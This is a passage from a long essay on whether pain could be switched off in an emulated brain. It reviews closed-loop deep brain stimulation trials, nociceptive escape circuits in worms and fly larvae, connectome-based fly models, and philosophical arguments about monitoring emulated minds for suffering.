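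The orbitofrontal signal also may not help cause pain. Shirvalkar and his colleagues accept that their formulas may have detected arousal or attention instead. In Schwaller (2023), *First Long-Term Brain Recordings in Chronic Pain Patients Yields “Biomarker”*, the pain researcher Paul Geha, who was not involved in the study, says the signal is probably "some kind of downstream phenomenon in the evaluation of pain experience". Shirvalkar told Schwaller that pain signals almost certainly extend across many regions and that nobody had yet tested whether changing the signals he found would relieve pain.

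An implant could still use the signal to trigger stimulation even if the signal is only a consequence of pain. But the stimulation must also reach the right place, so the researchers had to search separately for a site.

### The UCSF closed-loop trial

The search was the first part of a trial that Shirvalkar and his colleagues described in an August 2025 preprint, *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*. The trial involved six people with neuropathic pain that no other treatment had relieved. Three had pain after a stroke, one had a spinal cord injury, one had nerve damage from chemotherapy, and one had complex regional pain syndrome, which causes severe pain in the limbs.

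Each person spent ten days in hospital with temporary electrodes in the brain. The candidate sites included the thalamus, the periaqueductal grey, the insula, the sensory and motor cortices and several parts of the cingulate cortex. Researchers stimulated each site in turn and asked the patient what happened to the pain. They also recorded brain activity and matched it to the patient's pain ratings.

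Chronic pain fluctuates by itself, so testing many sites can make a useless one look effective. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that pain drops by coincidence during stimulation of a useless site. Over 14 such sites, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77 per cent. The researchers therefore mixed in sham stimulation during the ten days, and neither the patients nor those testing them knew which stimulation was real.

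Five of the six had enough relief to receive permanent implants. The sixth, who had a rare condition after a stroke, had little and left the trial. Leriche, Wozny and colleagues (2026), in *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation*, explain that surgeons implanted two electrodes on each side of the brain, one for stimulating and one for recording. They compared recordings from before and after the second operation at 17 sites:

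| Patient | Sites |
|---|---|
| 1 | Anterior cingulate cortex (both sides), left caudate nucleus, right thalamus |
| 2 | Right anterior cingulate cortex, right thalamus |
| 3 | Lowest part of the anterior cingulate cortex (both sides), left globus pallidus, right thalamus |
| 4 | Left anterior cingulate cortex, left caudate nucleus, right thalamus |
| 5 | Left anterior cingulate cortex, left caudate nucleus, right thalamus, right superior frontal gyrus |

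The caudate nucleus and globus pallidus are structures deep in the brain that help control movement and habits. The superior frontal gyrus is a ridge along the top of the frontal lobe.

Although the treatment was personalized and no two patients had the same set of sites, every patient had an electrode in the right thalamus and at least one in the cingulate cortex. This overlap is weak evidence of a bottleneck for chronic pain, because some of these electrodes were used only for recording, the researchers had chosen the candidate sites in advance, and the thalamus is large enough that two electrodes in it may affect quite different neurons.

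After some months of recording patients at home, the researchers programmed each implant to stimulate when its recordings indicated severe pain and to take account of whether the patient was asleep. For one patient, Ed Mowery, it took about a year to make the stimulation work reliably from his signals. The devices ended up stimulating between 7 and 55 per cent of the time.

The patients then received real and sham stimulation without knowing which was which. Lindell reports in *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* that pain intensity fell by 50 per cent on average with real stimulation and rose with the sham. Oman Observer reports a fall of about 60 per cent in average daily pain and almost no benefit from the sham. Patients also took 18 per cent more steps with real stimulation and 1 per cent more with the sham. Two patients have since stopped taking pain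 medication and two have cut down sharply. Follow-up averaged 22 months, and relief lasted up to three and a half years in some patients.

These results are impressive for people who had not been helped by any other treatment, and they lasted much longer than most placebo effects in laboratory studies. They have not yet appeared in a journal, and the July 2026 paper by Leriche and colleagues, who include Shirvalkar, still cites the preprint.

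The operations also did harm. One patient got an infection, and surgeons had to remove the device from one side of her brain. Another had trouble speaking for several months, and Mowery had a brief seizure during the mapping.

### Whether the decoding mattered

The trial compared the whole treatment with a sham, so it cannot show which part worked. Each patient had stimulation sites chosen for them, stimulation triggered by their own brain signals, and regular contact with a team that knew them well. Nobody tested the same sites with continuous stimulation or with pulses at random times. Andre Machado, a neurosurgeon at the Cleveland Clinic who was not involved, told the New York Times that either of these might have helped the patients too. Shirvalkar agreed that the trial was "not proof that it's necessary" to personalise the treatment.

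The simplest explanation is that most of the relief came from finding a good stimulation site. Mowery's pain stopped suddenly in hospital, long before his device could respond to his brain signals. Decoding may matter more for making relief last, if the brain does adapt to continuous stimulation, but results from five patients without a comparison group can't establish that.

There is also some doubt about the sham. Lindell describes it as stimulation outside the best location, while the Oman Observer describes it as inactive. Patients would have found off-target stimulation harder to recognize as a sham. They had also already received a period of stimulation that everyone knew was real. Losing an effective treatment could temporarily worsen pain, which would explain why it rose under the sham and would make the real treatment look better by comparison.

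In the four patients of the 2023 study, the formulas missed 16 to 38 per cent of the high-pain recordings and raised false alarms in 18 to 44 per cent of the others. A false alarm does little more than give the patient some unnecessary current, so doctors can set the threshold for stimulation low to detect more of the pain.

Stimulation may also gradually change the signal. Leriche and colleagues found that the main rhythm at all 17 sites was within one cycle per second of its earlier value when recorded again in an operation 19 to 88 days later. But at the sites that received current, the similarity between the recordings no longer depended on how accurately surgeons had returned to the same spot. The stimulation may have altered the tissue's activity. This finding is tentative because there were only a handful of sites of each kind. If it is right, a device could slowly become less accurate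 at detecting the pain it is treating.

### A second group, and what patients had to say

A group at Stanford University has since tried a similar search in three people with severe facial pain. Researchers stimulated different places in the brain through temporary electrodes over three days, according to Origo's *Megtalálhatják a fájdalom ellenszerét az agyban* (2026). No setting gave one patient meaningful relief. The other two improved, and one of them, a woman in her forties, received four permanent electrodes and was still better after a year. This independent attempt is encouraging, but three patients are too few to estimate a success rate.

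Across the two groups, seven of nine people had relief during the mapping. The other two may have needed stimulation at a site the researchers never tried, or at several sites at once, or their pain may be of a kind that stimulation through a few electrodes can't relieve. The trials can't distinguish between these possibilities because surgeons can put only a limited number of electrodes into a living brain.

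Even where stimulation worked, the relief was usually partial. A 50 per cent reduction takes a pain of 8 down to 4, and someone at that level may be able to return to work but still hurt all day. Mowery still has about one bad day a week. Relief from stimulating a few sites also doesn't show that the rest of the brain has stopped producing pain, since the current may only be suppressing it.

The researchers used patients' own pain ratings to choose the stimulation sites, train the formulas and judge the result. When a formula's output conflicted with a patient's rating, they relied on the rating. An emulated rat could not provide such ratings. The device also waits for signs of pain before it acts. Mowery describes feeling the pain in his foot "pop up" and then go away.

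## Nociceptive circuits in worms and flies

Surgeons can put only a few electrodes into a person's brain, so nobody can check what every part of it contributes to pain. Biologists come much closer to this in small animals. In the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, they can kill, silence or activate single identified neurons and watch whether the animal still escapes from harm. These animals are also likely to be among the first that anyone emulates. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend perfecting the methods on worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish before trying mammals. If escape from harm has a single switch in any animal, it should be easiest to find here. (Escape is all that these experiments measure, and whether the animals also feel pain is a separate question.)

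### A worm with 302 neurons

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. Its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons by the traditional count, and biologists have named them all. A pair of sensory neurons in the head, called ASH, responds to repellent chemicals, concentrated solutions and touches on the nose. Another pair, PVD, branches over most of the body and responds to harsh touch and cold. Both pairs send signals to the command neurons, a few pairs of cells that make the worm crawl backwards or forwards.

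In *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis*, Chung, Clark and colleagues (2006) used laser pulses to cut the dendrites of ASH, the fibres through which these neurons sense the outside world. They then tested how many worms crossed a ring of concentrated glycerol, which worms normally avoid. None of the 24 worms that had a sham operation crossed it the next day. Of the worms with both ASH dendrites cut, 77 per cent crossed after one day and 93 per cent after three. Cutting the dendrites of AFD, a pair of neurons that sense temperature, made almost no difference. Disabling ASH therefore came close to switching off the worms' avoidance of this one kind of harm.

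Killing the PVD neurons mainly makes a worm less responsive to harsh touch on the body. The worm can still retreat from chemicals that the ASH neurons detect. Killing the command neurons for backward movement has a broader effect, because the worm then reverses poorly for any reason. We can learn little about nociception from this, since the worm may still detect the harmful stimulus.

Escape from heat depends on other neurons. Thapliyal, Gopinath and Glauser (2026), in *Starvation transforms signal encoding in C. elegans thermoresponsive neurons*, warmed worms by 2 to 8 °C with four-second infrared pulses and counted how many reversed. Killing AFD, the best-known pair of temperature-sensing neurons, had no significant effect, and killing both AFD and another heat-sensitive pair, FLP, had only a mild one. But worms without a third pair, AWC, hardly responded. The researchers killed the neurons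 genetically, which may also have changed how the rest of the worm's nervous system developed.

AWC neurons use two chemical messengers to trigger the reversal, glutamate and a small protein called FLP-6. Worms with impaired glutamate release still responded to mild heat, and worms without FLP-6 responded weakly at every heat level. Worms with both defects barely responded. Blocking either messenger alone would therefore leave part of the escape response intact, even though a single pair of neurons releases both.

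Hunger had nearly the same effect as killing AWC. After six hours without food, normal worms reversed hardly more often during the heat than without it. This effect depended on another pair of neurons, ASI, since starved worms without ASI still escaped. Someone who judged an emulated worm's nociception by its escapes could easily mistake the effect of hunger for that of a successful edit.

### Degeneracy in a tiny nervous system

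Worms also move towards cooler places when they are warmer than the temperature at which they grew up. Three pairs of neurons, AFD, AWC and ASI, contribute to this behaviour, which is gentler than escape. Beverly, Anbil and Sengupta (2011), in *Degeneracy and Neuromodulation among Thermosensory Neurons Contribute to Robust Thermosensory Behaviors*, found that different combinations of these neurons are necessary and sufficient under different conditions. The review *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli* also reports that killing AWC or ASI changes this navigation without fully disrupting it. Because the system is degenerate, an experimenter who tested the neurons under only one set of conditions could wrongly conclude that one of them does nothing.

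The effect of silencing neurons also depends on how long the silencing lasts. Starvation changes how worms navigate by temperature, and earlier work had found that briefly silencing certain neurons prevents this change. Yeon, Takeishi and Sengupta (2021), in *Chronic vs acute manipulations reveal degeneracy in a thermosensory neuron network*, silenced the same neurons permanently, and the change still occurred because other mechanisms compensated. Songbirds similarly recovered their songs after permanent damage to Nif.

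Not every worm behaviour seems to have a substitute route. The worms that had permanently lost AWC still showed little escape from heat. At least in these experiments, degeneracy seems to protect a worm's search for a comfortable temperature better than its escape from a dangerous one.

### How a fly larva rolls away

The larva of the fruit fly *Drosophila* has about 10,000 neurons. When a parasitic wasp pierces its skin to lay eggs inside it, the larva bends into a C shape, rolls sideways like a corkscrew and then crawls away fast. According to *Useful road maps*, it can also respond to a threat by crawling faster or backing away, and rolling is the most vigorous of these reactions. Class IV neurons, sensory cells that branch beneath the skin, detect the wasp's sting. *Neural circuits driving larval locomotion in Drosophila* reports that larvae need these neurons to defend themselves against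 wasps.

Ohyama, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2015) worked out much of the circuit behind the roll in *A multilevel multimodal circuit enhances action selection in Drosophila*. They gave chosen neurons a heat-sensitive ion channel, so warming the larva to about 30 °C activated them. A loudspeaker produced a vibration like a wasp's wingbeat. Vibration alone caused almost no rolling, but adding it to class IV activity made larvae roll much more often than expected from the two effects separately.

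The researchers then traced the connections in electron microscope images. The class IV neurons and the cells that sense vibration both connect to the Basins, four types of neuron in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. Basin-2 and Basin-4 receive plenty of both signals, whereas Basin-1 and Basin-3 receive almost only vibration signals. Further along, signals from the Basins converge on a single pair of neurons they named Goro, from the Japanese for rolling.

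| Neurons activated | Larvae that rolled |
|---|---|
| Basin-4 | 45% |
| Basin-4 and Basin-1 | 70% |
| The Goro pair | 76% |

Activating Basin-1 alone doesn't make larvae roll, so it strengthens an escape that other neurons begin. Silencing Basin-4 significantly reduced rolling when larvae received a simulated sting and vibration together, and so did silencing a group of neurons that included Goro. This is weaker evidence that Goro is necessary, because the group also included some brain neurons. Activating only those brain neurons did not cause rolling.

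The two Goro neurons, which can make three-quarters of larvae roll, look like a switch for a single movement. When the researchers activated Goro with light, larvae rolled but did not then crawl away fast, whereas they did after activation of Basin-4. A larva without Goro might still crawl away from a wasp.

Silencing Goro would also leave most of the signals about the sting intact. The Basins connect to 31 types of neuron, ten of which send fibres up to the brain. Signals reach Goro by a short route within the nerve cord and by a longer one through the brain. The short route works even without a brain, but silencing some neurons on the longer one reduced rolling. If a larva experiences being stung, that experience probably depends on the signals that reach its brain, which silencing Goro would not stop.

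Later work suggests that the circuit is more complex than a simple chain. *Feedback inhibition by a descending GABAergic neuron regulates timing of escape behavior* reports that Basin-4 starts a roll and Basin-2 keeps it going, while an inhibitory neuron, SeIN128, can shorten the roll or make it less likely. *Neural circuits underlying context-dependent competition between defensive actions in Drosophila larvae* reports that A19c neurons also promote rolling. Noxious cold involves a different class of sensory neuron, class III, which also connects to the Basins (*Neural substrates of cold nociception in Drosophila larva*). Silencing class IV neurons would therefore be a good way to block signals about a wasp's sting, but not about every kind of harm.

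### Adult flies after an injury

A larva's heightened sensitivity after an injury soon fades, so researchers study lasting sensitivity in adult flies (*The Genetics of Neuropathic Pain from Model Organisms to Clinical Application*). Healthy adults jump repeatedly on a surface at 42 °C but rarely at 38 °C. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* reports that suppressing the heat-sensitive channel TrpA1 in certain sensory neurons completely stopped healthy flies from jumping at 42 °C.

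After losing a middle leg, flies begin to jump at 38 °C too. This change is absent on the first day and develops over about a week. *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization* describes an experiment to find its source. Stimulating an intact leg made the fly's jump muscles respond, and this required the brain. Stimulating the injured leg produced no response because its sensory neurons were degenerating. The flies had therefore become more sensitive because of a change in the central nervous system, not because of overactive nerves in the stump.

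*Drosophila pain sensitization and modulation unveiled by a novel pain model* attributes the change to the loss of inhibitory circuits that normally suppress nociceptive signals. Craig explains pain after a stroke in the thalamus in a similar way. An emulator could stop an injured fly's jumping by silencing the sensory neurons in its remaining legs, but the circuits would stay altered, and the fly's sensitivity would presumably return when the input was restored.

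### Worm and fly models

Researchers have about ten complete connectomes, or maps of neurons and their connections, for *C. elegans*. For the adult fruit fly, they have a female brain and a complete male nervous system. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) added a single map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Nature* in June. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome* reports that the neurons that drive muscles and glands mostly respond to sensory neurons in the same part of the body, and that long-range connections link these local loops. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* presents this as a challenge to the idea that one centre controls behaviour. The finding also makes it less likely that behaviour could be switched off in one place.

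A connectome does not specify how strongly each connection acts, or what signals pass between neurons outside those connections. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that activated worm neurons one at a time and recorded the others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, including FLP-6, which contributes to its response to heat. A model built from the wiring alone would probably get that response wrong.

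The best-known worm model is OpenWorm, which began in 2011. Its simulated neurons move a simulated body, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that information does not yet flow back from the body to the neurons. A model without that feedback can't retreat from something it has touched. A newer model, BAAIWorm, includes the environment and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawling. None of the models Zanichelli and colleagues rated did well on all ten measures, and most omit learning and the chemicals that change how circuits behave.

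In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had put an emulated fruit fly brain into a simulated body (The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). In its video, the fly walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 neurons. Every 15 milliseconds, a program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and passes the result to a controller already trained to walk like a fly.

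Eon lists many limitations of its model. The neurons are simplified, and the model has essentially no learning, hunger or hormones. The researchers chose by hand how strongly brain activity should affect movement. The model also lacks the nerve cord, where most signals from the legs enter the nervous system. Neurons that detect an approaching object can activate escape neurons, but the body does not yet carry out the escape. Eon describes inputs for taste, smell, sight and touch but none for nociception, so an experimenter could not yet test a painkiller on the model.

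Independent specialists doubted that the brain model did much to produce the behaviour. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the controller can already make the body walk and groom, so it can turn almost any signal into fly-like behaviour. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, thinks a proper test would compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* also asked for evidence of known brain activity in the model, such as the signal that tracks a fly's heading.

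Two weeks after the announcement, University of Washington researchers made the same point in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained a network between them until the fly walked realistically (reported in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). A worm has no legs, so the walking could not show that the model had captured how a fly's nervous system works. The paper's reviewers agreed with the warning but wanted better controls, such as replacing the worm's wiring with random connections. One also noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm network may have supplied a useful rhythm.

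Training can make a connectome model perform well without making it accurate. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the fly's connectome as the structure of a controller and trained it by trial and error to move a simulated body. The controller reliably produced several kinds of movement. But if researchers silenced the escape neurons in such a model and then trained it further, it might learn to escape through a neural pathway that no fly uses for escape.

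### Silencing escape in a model

An accurate emulation of a worm or a fly larva would make it easy to silence ASH, class IV neurons or Goro. Biologists have already shown in living animals that silencing these neurons reduces particular escape behaviors.

An emulator could also look for combinations of neurons that nobody has thought of. A worm's 302 neurons form 4,545,100 possible groups of three. If each test took ten seconds, one computer could try them all in about a year and a half, and a thousand could do it in half a day. For a fly brain of 140,000 neurons, the same search would take one computer about 145 million years. A brute-force search for the worm's switches is therefore realistic, but researchers would first need to use the connectome to rule out most of the fly's groups.

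Even a complete list of such switches would show only how to stop an emulated animal from escaping. If the animal feels pain, some of those switches might prevent the pain, while others might leave the animal in pain and unable to escape.

### Whether a fly feels pain

Some fly studies seem to assume that flies feel pain. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry* describes 42 °C as a temperature that healthy flies perceive as painful, and the evidence for this is that they jump. Jumping shows nociception, but whether it also shows pain is disputed.

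The case for pain in flies rests largely on evidence that their behaviour is more than reflex. A fly needs its brain to jump when its leg is heated, and an injury can leave it hypersensitive to warmth long afterwards. In people, that kind of lasting hypersensitivity usually hurts. The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron have argued that insects could have simple experiences. They think the insect brain does what Merker believes the vertebrate midbrain does, combining information about the animal's needs, position and surroundings to guide its movements. They doubt that the worm does this, because it mostly reacts to its immediate surroundings.

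However, sensitisation doesn't require conscious experience. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* notes that in mammals it can arise at the site of an injury or in the spinal cord, and few people think that a spinal cord feels anything by itself. Flexible behaviour isn't decisive evidence of pain either. Thapliyal's worms, with only 302 neurons, suppressed their escape from heat when they were starving. Anyone who takes such flexibility as proof of pain in flies would have to accept that worms feel pain too.

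Insects also often fail to protect their wounds. Some keep walking normally on a crushed foot, and a locust may go on eating while a mantis eats it. This is evidence that such injuries don't cause insects constant pain, but it doesn't show that insects can't feel pain, since Beecher's soldiers certainly could and they also had serious wounds that did not hurt. Key's requirements for consciousness would exclude flies, because their brains have nothing he would accept in place of a layered cortex. But those requirements have the same weakness for flies as for fish.

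Insects' brains may be able to turn nociceptive signals up or down, as mammals' brains do. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* concludes that insects can become sensitised but that the brain's influence on this is unknown. In fly larvae, the neuron SeIN128 inhibits Basin-2, which receives nociceptive signals, and this suggests that larvae have at least some descending control. Such control would make nociception in flies more like nociception in humans, but it would not show that flies feel pain.

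A more informative experiment would copy Oswell's, in which injured mice learned to prefer a chamber where light silenced some of their neurons. If injured flies also sought out such a place, and uninjured ones did not, it would be harder to explain their behaviour as a reflex. Given the evidence, I think pain is a serious possibility in adult flies and much less likely in *C. elegans*, but no experiment has come close to settling either question.

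### From flies to mammals

Even a perfect painkiller for an emulated fly might not help us much in making one for a mouse. Every worm has the same named neurons, and every larva has a pair of Goro neurons in the same place, so an edit that works in one animal should work in nearly all of them. People seem to vary much more, as Lee's two volunteers with fibromyalgia did.

The neurons that act as switches in worms and flies also control something simpler than pain. The Goro neurons make a fly larva roll, and the nearest human equivalent is probably the spinal circuit that pulls a hand off a hot pan. Silencing that circuit would stop the reflex but would not reduce the pain of the burn.

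A mouse's brain has hundreds of times as many neurons as a fly's, and nobody has a complete map of it. The mouse forebrain can also sustain pain in ways that have no known counterpart in a fly larva. Blocking sensory neurons stops a healthy fly from jumping off a hot surface, but many people feel pain in an amputated limb.

Another problem is that pain can return months after surgeons cut the spinothalamic tract, partly because the nervous system changes in response to the cut. Current fly models don't learn, so their connections never change and a successful edit would keep working for as long as the program ran. An accurate emulation of a mouse would have to include those changes, so the pain might come back.

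## Whether pain could be switched off in a brain emulation

Nobody can emulate a mouse yet, but a few philosophers have asked what obligations people would have to an emulated one. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, he advises assuming that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treating it accordingly. In most countries, researchers are expected to relieve a laboratory rat's pain where they can, so the virtual painkillers he suggested in interviews are a natural extension of the principle.

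The principle also makes the painkillers harder to justify. When Ars Technica asked Sandberg what would show that an emulated animal was not conscious, his simplest example was electrical activity unlike the real animal's. Leaving out a pain system would make the activity look different. A small edit wouldn't matter much, since a rat on morphine also has unusual brain activity and nobody concludes that it is unconscious. But the more researchers change the model, the less we can infer about its feelings from the original rat.

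### Monitoring an emulation for suffering

In 2022, the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent for this problem. Developers would create an advanced digital mind only if they had a way of knowing what its experiences were like. They would then monitor it and keep it out of states with the "functional markers" of suffering, meaning the reports, behaviour and brain activity that go with suffering in people.

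Saad and Bradley use a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers to infer what a digital mind feels. Scientists replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, a few at a time, and each chip does exactly what the old neuron did. Suppose the person is in severe pain at the start but the finished digital brain feels none. Then at some stage, replacing a tenth of the brain or less must have changed the pain. The scientists could switch that part back and forth, and the pain would come and go. But because every part would still do the same job, the person would keep saying that nothing had changed. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss this, and conclude that the digital brain must feel much as the original did.

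The argument is weaker for gradual changes. If a pain of 8 out of 10 faded evenly over ten replacements, each would lower it by only 0.8, which many people might not notice. Saad and Bradley accept that the argument can't rule out slight differences, but these can add up.

They think whole-brain emulation suits their strategy better than other ways of building digital minds, because an emulation copies the organisation of a human brain. The basic strategy therefore rules out removing an emulation's "pain center". No normal person has a brain organised like that, so the developers could no longer use the thought experiment to work out what the emulation felt. The developers could instead keep the emulation away from harmful stimuli, or change how it processes them without altering its basic organisation.

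Saad and Bradley also consider relaxing the rule. Developers might be allowed to copy people in unusual states, such as someone who has taken an opioid, because those people can say how they feel. Or developers might engineer an artificial form of pain asymbolia without the side effects. This suggests checking any painkilling edit by asking whether a real person has ever been in a similar state and described it.

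The monitoring would need a reliable list of pain markers. Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when pain is rare, and it can miss a kind of pain that nobody trained it to detect.

Bradley and Saad are less hopeful in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of people and trains for millions of subjective years. For much of that time, Emma's brain is in states outside the normal human range, so nobody could be confident that she wasn't suffering. The company also has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than to prevent suffering. They write that developing Emma with a "disabled pain center" might reduce her suffering but would probably impair her ability to function. They compare this with the difficulty of keeping a person out of one psychological state while leaving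 the rest of their psychology intact.

Emma's history makes her an especially hard case, since a faithful copy of one person would at least start in a normal human state. Bradley and Saad also support their claim about functioning with comparisons rather than evidence about pain, and whether the claim is true depends on the edit. An emulation without nociceptive input might manage well in a virtual body that can't be injured, but a virtual lobotomy would remove much more than its distress about pain.

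### An argument against any switch

The evidence from lesions and brain scans suggests a more general objection to Sandberg's proposal:

1. Pain is distributed, meaning that it depends on activity in many parts of the brain.
2. A distributed function has no single part that is necessary for it.
3. Silencing can end a function only by acting on a single part that is necessary for it.
4. So there is no switch for pain, because no silencing would end it.

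The conclusion is false as it stands, because a general anaesthetic ends pain by suppressing activity in much of the brain. Since the conclusion follows from the premises, at least one of them must be wrong, and what an emulator could hope to do depends on which.

The first premise has plenty of support, but brain scans support it less than they seem to. A region's activity can predict pain without helping to produce it, and Oswell's mouse study showed that a small group of cells can influence activity in many regions. The evidence that pain can survive the loss of particular regions supports the premise better, because it comes from removing those regions.

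### Pain as several kinds

The first premise also treats pain as one thing. Real Life's *Worlds of Pain* quotes a joke from a 1978 essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which the brain's pain centre contains two little men, and one beats the other with chains when a light comes on. Calling a region the pain centre doesn't explain why its activity hurts. Dennett also argued in that essay that our ordinary beliefs about pain contradict one another. We think that pain is awful by its nature and that people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain, yet patients on morphine sincerely report pains that don't bother them. Anyone who wants to remove pain from an emulation has to decide which of these beliefs to give up.

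The philosopher Jennifer Corns argues that pain is not a natural kind, a category like gold or water about which scientists can make reliable generalisations. According to *Entangled brains and the experience of pains*, she thinks the cellular interactions that determine a pain differ between people, and within one person over time. Sabrina Coninx agrees that pains are disunified, but thinks they resemble one another enough to support generalisations that help doctors.

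Pain specialists divide pain into nociceptive, neuropathic and nociplastic types. Nociplastic pain, a category introduced in 2016, comes from altered nociception without obvious damage. If the three types have different mechanisms, each may depend on fewer parts of the brain than pain in general does. An emulator might then need several switches, such as one for the pain of a burn and another for phantom pain.

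Corns's claim about change over time would be a bigger problem, because a switch that worked at first might fail months later. The evidence for this claim is mixed. Lee's two volunteers with fibromyalgia needed different formulas, but each person's formula worked on sessions spread over half a year. In Shirvalkar's patients, the signals that predicted pain also stayed much the same for months. Mechanisms seem to differ between people, but they may be fairly stable within one person, at least until a lesion disturbs them.

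Hardcastle, who wrote *Entangled brains*, thinks pain has a basis in the brain. She describes each pain as a changing pattern across many cells, and compares brains to whirlpools, which are patterns in water. This comparison doesn't rule out a way to switch pain off, because putting the plug back in a bath ends the whirlpool even though no particular drop of water is necessary for it.

Pain doesn't have to be a natural kind for someone to switch it off in a brain emulation. Botanists don't recognise weeds as a kind, but a gardener can still clear a flower bed by pulling them all up. Similarly, someone running an emulation could disable every process that produces pain, though it would be hard to know when they had found them all.

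### Distributed functions that one can still stop

The second premise confuses a distributed function, which involves many parts, with a degenerate one, in which some parts can do the work of others. A bicycle moves because of its pedals, chain and wheels, and removing any of them stops it. A distributed function can therefore have many necessary parts, each a place to switch it off, and only a degenerate function can have none.

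Both situations seem to occur with pain. Nothing appears to substitute for Nav1.7 when someone touches a hot pan. But pain often returns after surgeons cut the spinothalamic tract, and Feinstein's patient still suffered from pain despite lacking most of the regions that researchers link with its unpleasantness. So the premise may hold for some kinds of pain in some parts of the nervous system, but it can't hold for every distributed function.

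Some functions are both spread out and self-contained. The immune system has cells all over the body, but it is still a distinct system with its own job, and a drug that acts on one type of immune cell can weaken it everywhere. The philosophers Laurenz Casser and Sam Clarke argue that pain processing is modular, meaning that it works largely independently of what a person believes. For example, knowing that a vaccination is harmless does not stop the needle from hurting. A module in this sense does not have to be in one place.

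If pain were modular in this sense, Sandberg's proposal would look more promising, since removing a self-contained system should do limited damage to the rest. But placebo experiments show that beliefs affect pain, usually by a modest amount. Casser and Clarke can allow for some outside influence, but the more there is, the less self-contained the system seems. A system can also process its own information while sharing neurons with other systems, and those neurons would be hard to silence without disrupting the other systems.

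### Silencing many parts at once

The third premise is false. If any one of three routes can sustain pain, none of them is necessary for it, but silencing all three ends it. Surgeons can rarely try this because each added lesion does more irreversible harm. Their failure to find one place in the brain that is necessary for pain is therefore weak evidence about what an emulator could do by silencing several places at once.

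A better objection to a switch than the numbered argument is an empirical one, that any group of neurons large enough to end every pain would also have many other functions. The parabrachial complex helps to control breathing and wakefulness, and most of the cortex that responds to pain also responds to other salient events. However, silencing the amygdala neurons that Corder studied made mice less eager to escape from pain without making them bolder in general. This makes a selective switch for one aspect of pain plausible, at least in mice, but leaves open whether a selective switch could end all pain.

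### What an emulation changes

An emulator could silence neurons far more precisely than any biologist. Oswell's virus worked only in the tissue it reached, but a program could silence every cell of the chosen type at once, either throughout the brain or only in the cingulate cortex on both sides. This would require a scan that recorded which receptors each neuron carries, because a wiring map alone does not show them.

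The emulator could also undo the edit completely by restoring a saved copy of the brain's state. This would make it easier to find out whether silencing had only temporarily disrupted the rest of the brain, as it did in Otchy's songbirds. One copy could keep the edit for a simulated month while another kept it for a minute.

Copies would make nearly perfect controls. Two copies of the same person could start from the same state, in the same room, with the same burn, and differ only in the edit. Neither would know which one had been edited, so expectation could not explain a difference between their pain ratings. The result would apply only to that person, however. Testing more copies would make it more precise but would give almost no information about how other people vary.

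Speed would help with pain that returns slowly. According to Ars Technica, software brains might run a million times faster than ours, so a simulated year would take about 32 seconds. But if the pain came back after three months, the copy would have nine months of it in the remaining 24 seconds, before an observer could react. An automatic monitor would have to stop the program, and it might not detect that kind of pain.

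### What each edit would miss

| Edit | What it would miss | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking input | Phantom pain and other pain that the brain sustains by itself | People born with a disabled Nav1.7 channel |
| Deleting regions | Pain from surviving routes, and new pain that the deletion causes | Patients after strokes or surgery |
| Silencing unpleasantness circuits | Unpleasantness that other circuits produce, and suffering other than pain | Patients who take morphine |
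| Closed-loop control | Any pain that the controller's formula fails to recognise | Patients with implants that respond to their brain activity |

Blocking nociceptive input is the easiest edit to justify under Saad and Bradley's strategy. A person sitting comfortably in a safe room also receives very few nociceptive signals, so the edit could leave the brain in a state that people have already reported on. Blocking every signal, including touch, would be more like a spinal injury. Blocking nociceptive input would help most in an emulation of a healthy animal and least in an emulation of one that was already in chronic pain when scanned.

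Deleting regions is the hardest option to justify. It makes the emulation least like the original brain, and patients with lesions have sometimes developed worse pain than before.

Morphine is a good human precedent for silencing unpleasantness circuits. The main weakness of this edit is that it leaves other sources of suffering in place. An emulated rat without unpleasant pain could still be frightened or thirsty. As Ars Technica points out, Sandberg's suggestion assumes that pain is an animal's only source of suffering, though Sandberg himself worries about emulations living in monotonous surroundings or with damaged brains.

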